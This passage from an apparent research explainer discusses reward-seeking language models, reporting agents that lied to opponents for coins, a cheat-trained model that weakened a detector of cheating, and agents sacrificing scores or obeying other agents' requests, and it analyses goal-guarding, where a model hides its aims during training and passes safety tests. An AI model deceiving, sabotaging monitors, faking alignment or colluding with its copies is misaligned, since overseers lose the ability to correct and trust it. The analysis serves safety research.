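| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The researchers also trained new agents to do as well as possible against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to lie about which hand beats which to take more coins. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate. Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable, since two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play and all three attempts with Olmo3 7B failed. It also requires access to the partner's advantages during training and a partner that stays for several rounds.

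Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that a prompted model that is willing to help may stop helping after it is trained only on its own reward. Models trained on a shared reward, however, may keep helping even when they no longer share a reward with anyone.

### Reward in this episode or in others

A reward-seeking language model may seek reward only for the current episode (an on-episode reward seeker) or also for other episodes and copies (a beyond-episode reward seeker). An on-episode reward seeker gains nothing from being deployed later, so it has no reason to hide bad behaviour in order to be deployed. A beyond-episode reward seeker may conceal its aims and cooperate with its copies, which makes it much more dangerous.

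A 2026 argument about which of the two will result from training is based on how models might think of themselves. Text about AI systems usually refers to a model by a single name, and companies train all its copies to have the same character. A model that begins to seek reward may therefore count every copy's reward as its own. Weak evidence for this comes from a model that researchers had deliberately taught to cheat for reward. When asked to write a detector for such cheating, the model made the detector less effective, even though nobody would have used the detector on that episode.

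Whether this wider concern survives training depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose that in a fraction f of episodes, the model can help another episode by giving up c of its own reward. Its expected reward then has a slope of −fc in its probability of helping, so training pushes that probability down. If episodes are isolated, f is 0 and this pressure disappears, so the model can keep its concern for other episodes because it never gets a chance to act on it.

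Episodes might interact when several copies work on one codebase and each is rewarded for its own part, so a copy that helps with another's part loses time for its own. They also interact when developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to what it did in an earlier one. A model that wants to protect its future rewards may hide a trick that its developers would otherwise block, which lowers its score on the confession. Both examples assume individual reward. If the copies shared their reward, the slope would be f(b − c) and training would strengthen the concern.

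The main reply is that a beyond-episode reward seeker might notice the pressure and deliberately comply with it, refusing to help during training so that training doesn't change its goals, then helping later. This is called goal-guarding. Developers would find it hard to tell such a model from an on-episode reward seeker by its rewards. Seeking reward already requires a good understanding of how developers evaluate behaviour, which would make goal-guarding easier. Developers might also select these models unintentionally, because the models would try to pass safety tests.

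Three considerations weaken the reply. The two motives have the same target and differ only in scope, so training might turn one into the other with very little change. A model is also more likely to slip during training, because opportunities to help another copy are more tempting than the distant goals that other scheming models might have. And a model that cares about later episodes, but only those in the near future, would have little reason to protect its goals.

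The researchers who made this argument expect on-episode seekers to be the most common kind of reward-seeking model deployed in the near future. They tentatively put these at 55%, beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals at 25%, and beyond-episode seekers that don't at 20%. These figures don't measure how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place. They rest partly on the guess that models will not be very good at guarding their goals and that a model's idea of itself is easy to change. The researchers also warn that a model could change after training, for example if notes from other copies gradually widened what it cares about.

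### Agents that gave up their own scores

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents in separate evaluation runs gave up their own scores to help other agents, even though training on individual reward should discourage this.

One proposal is that the agents had learned it from a group reward. Suppose that five agents each receive the total number of tasks they solve. An agent with a chance s of solving its own task can abandon it and raise each of the other four agents' chances by d. The total rises on average if

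4d > s

To justify sacrificing its own success, an agent that is almost sure to succeed has to raise the others' chances by nearly 25 percentage points, while one with a 10% chance has to raise them by only 2.5. Training on hard tasks would therefore reinforce sacrifice, and agents might keep doing it in an evaluation where they no longer share a reward.

OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together on the same task, and that it believes some unplanned collaboration during training generalised from this. That supports part of the explanation, but the claim that these agents shared a reward is an inference. OpenAI did use a shared reward in its earlier system for the video game Dota 2, where a setting between 0 and 1 determined how much each player's reward depended on the team's average. Piche and colleagues' results make the generalisation plausible. Their agents trained on summed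 rewards kept giving coins to greedy opponents, although only the partner changed and the game stayed the same.

A rival proposal is that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings. Developers sometimes reward helper agents for the result achieved by the agent that coordinates them. A helper may not need to understand how its work contributes to that result, and working this out takes effort, so training could favour doing what the coordinator asks. Such an agent might then comply with a request from any other agent, even when this lowers its own score. Ants that follow chemical trails similarly serve the colony without calculating the benefit, and other species can mislead them. The proposal depends on how OpenAI rewards its helper agents, which is not public. Some published training systems pass the coordinator's reward to helpers, but Kimi's does not.

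Experiments could separate the two by varying the benefit and the instruction independently:

| Situation | If group reward is the cause | If instruction-following is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefit to others, nobody asks | Sacrifice | Little sacrifice |
| Almost no benefit, another agent asks | Little sacrifice | Sacrifice |
| Benefit grows, request stays the same | More sacrifice | Little change |

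In the July runs, some agents made sacrifices on their own initiative and reasoned about how this would help the other agents, while other sacrifices followed requests. The causes may have worked together, or the first agents may have acted for one reason and recruited others who complied for a different one.

An agent that seeks reward beyond its own episode would also make sacrifices. It should help copies of itself more readily than it helps a different company's model, and it should stop helping if the recipients' scores don't count. Models can also make sacrifices without any special training with other agents. Fable 5 made a sacrifice to warn its successor in Malenfant's scripted game, and several of Huynh and colleagues' models contributed to a pool that protected nothing.

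The most direct test would be to train separate copies of one model on individual reward, group reward and a coordinator's reward, then give them all the same evaluation with no shared score. Outside researchers could do this with small open models. For the agents in the July runs, OpenAI would have to disclose which rewards it used.
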